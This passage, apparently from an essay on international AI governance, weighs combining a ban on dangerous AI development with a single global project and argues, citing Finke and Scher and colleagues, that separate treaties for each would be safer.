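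Some agreements would combine the two hypotheticals. Finke points out that a single global project could reduce the pressure to race and let its members spend more on safety, and Scher and colleagues suggest one as a condition for lifting their ban. If the project were the only place where dangerous development was legal, it would serve part of the ban's purpose and deserve some of its protection. But Finke warns that if the ban could end only after a particular country had joined the project, that country could keep the ban in force by staying out. Separate treaties for the ban and the project would be safer, because a government that no longer wanted to pay for the project could leave it and still be bound by the ban.
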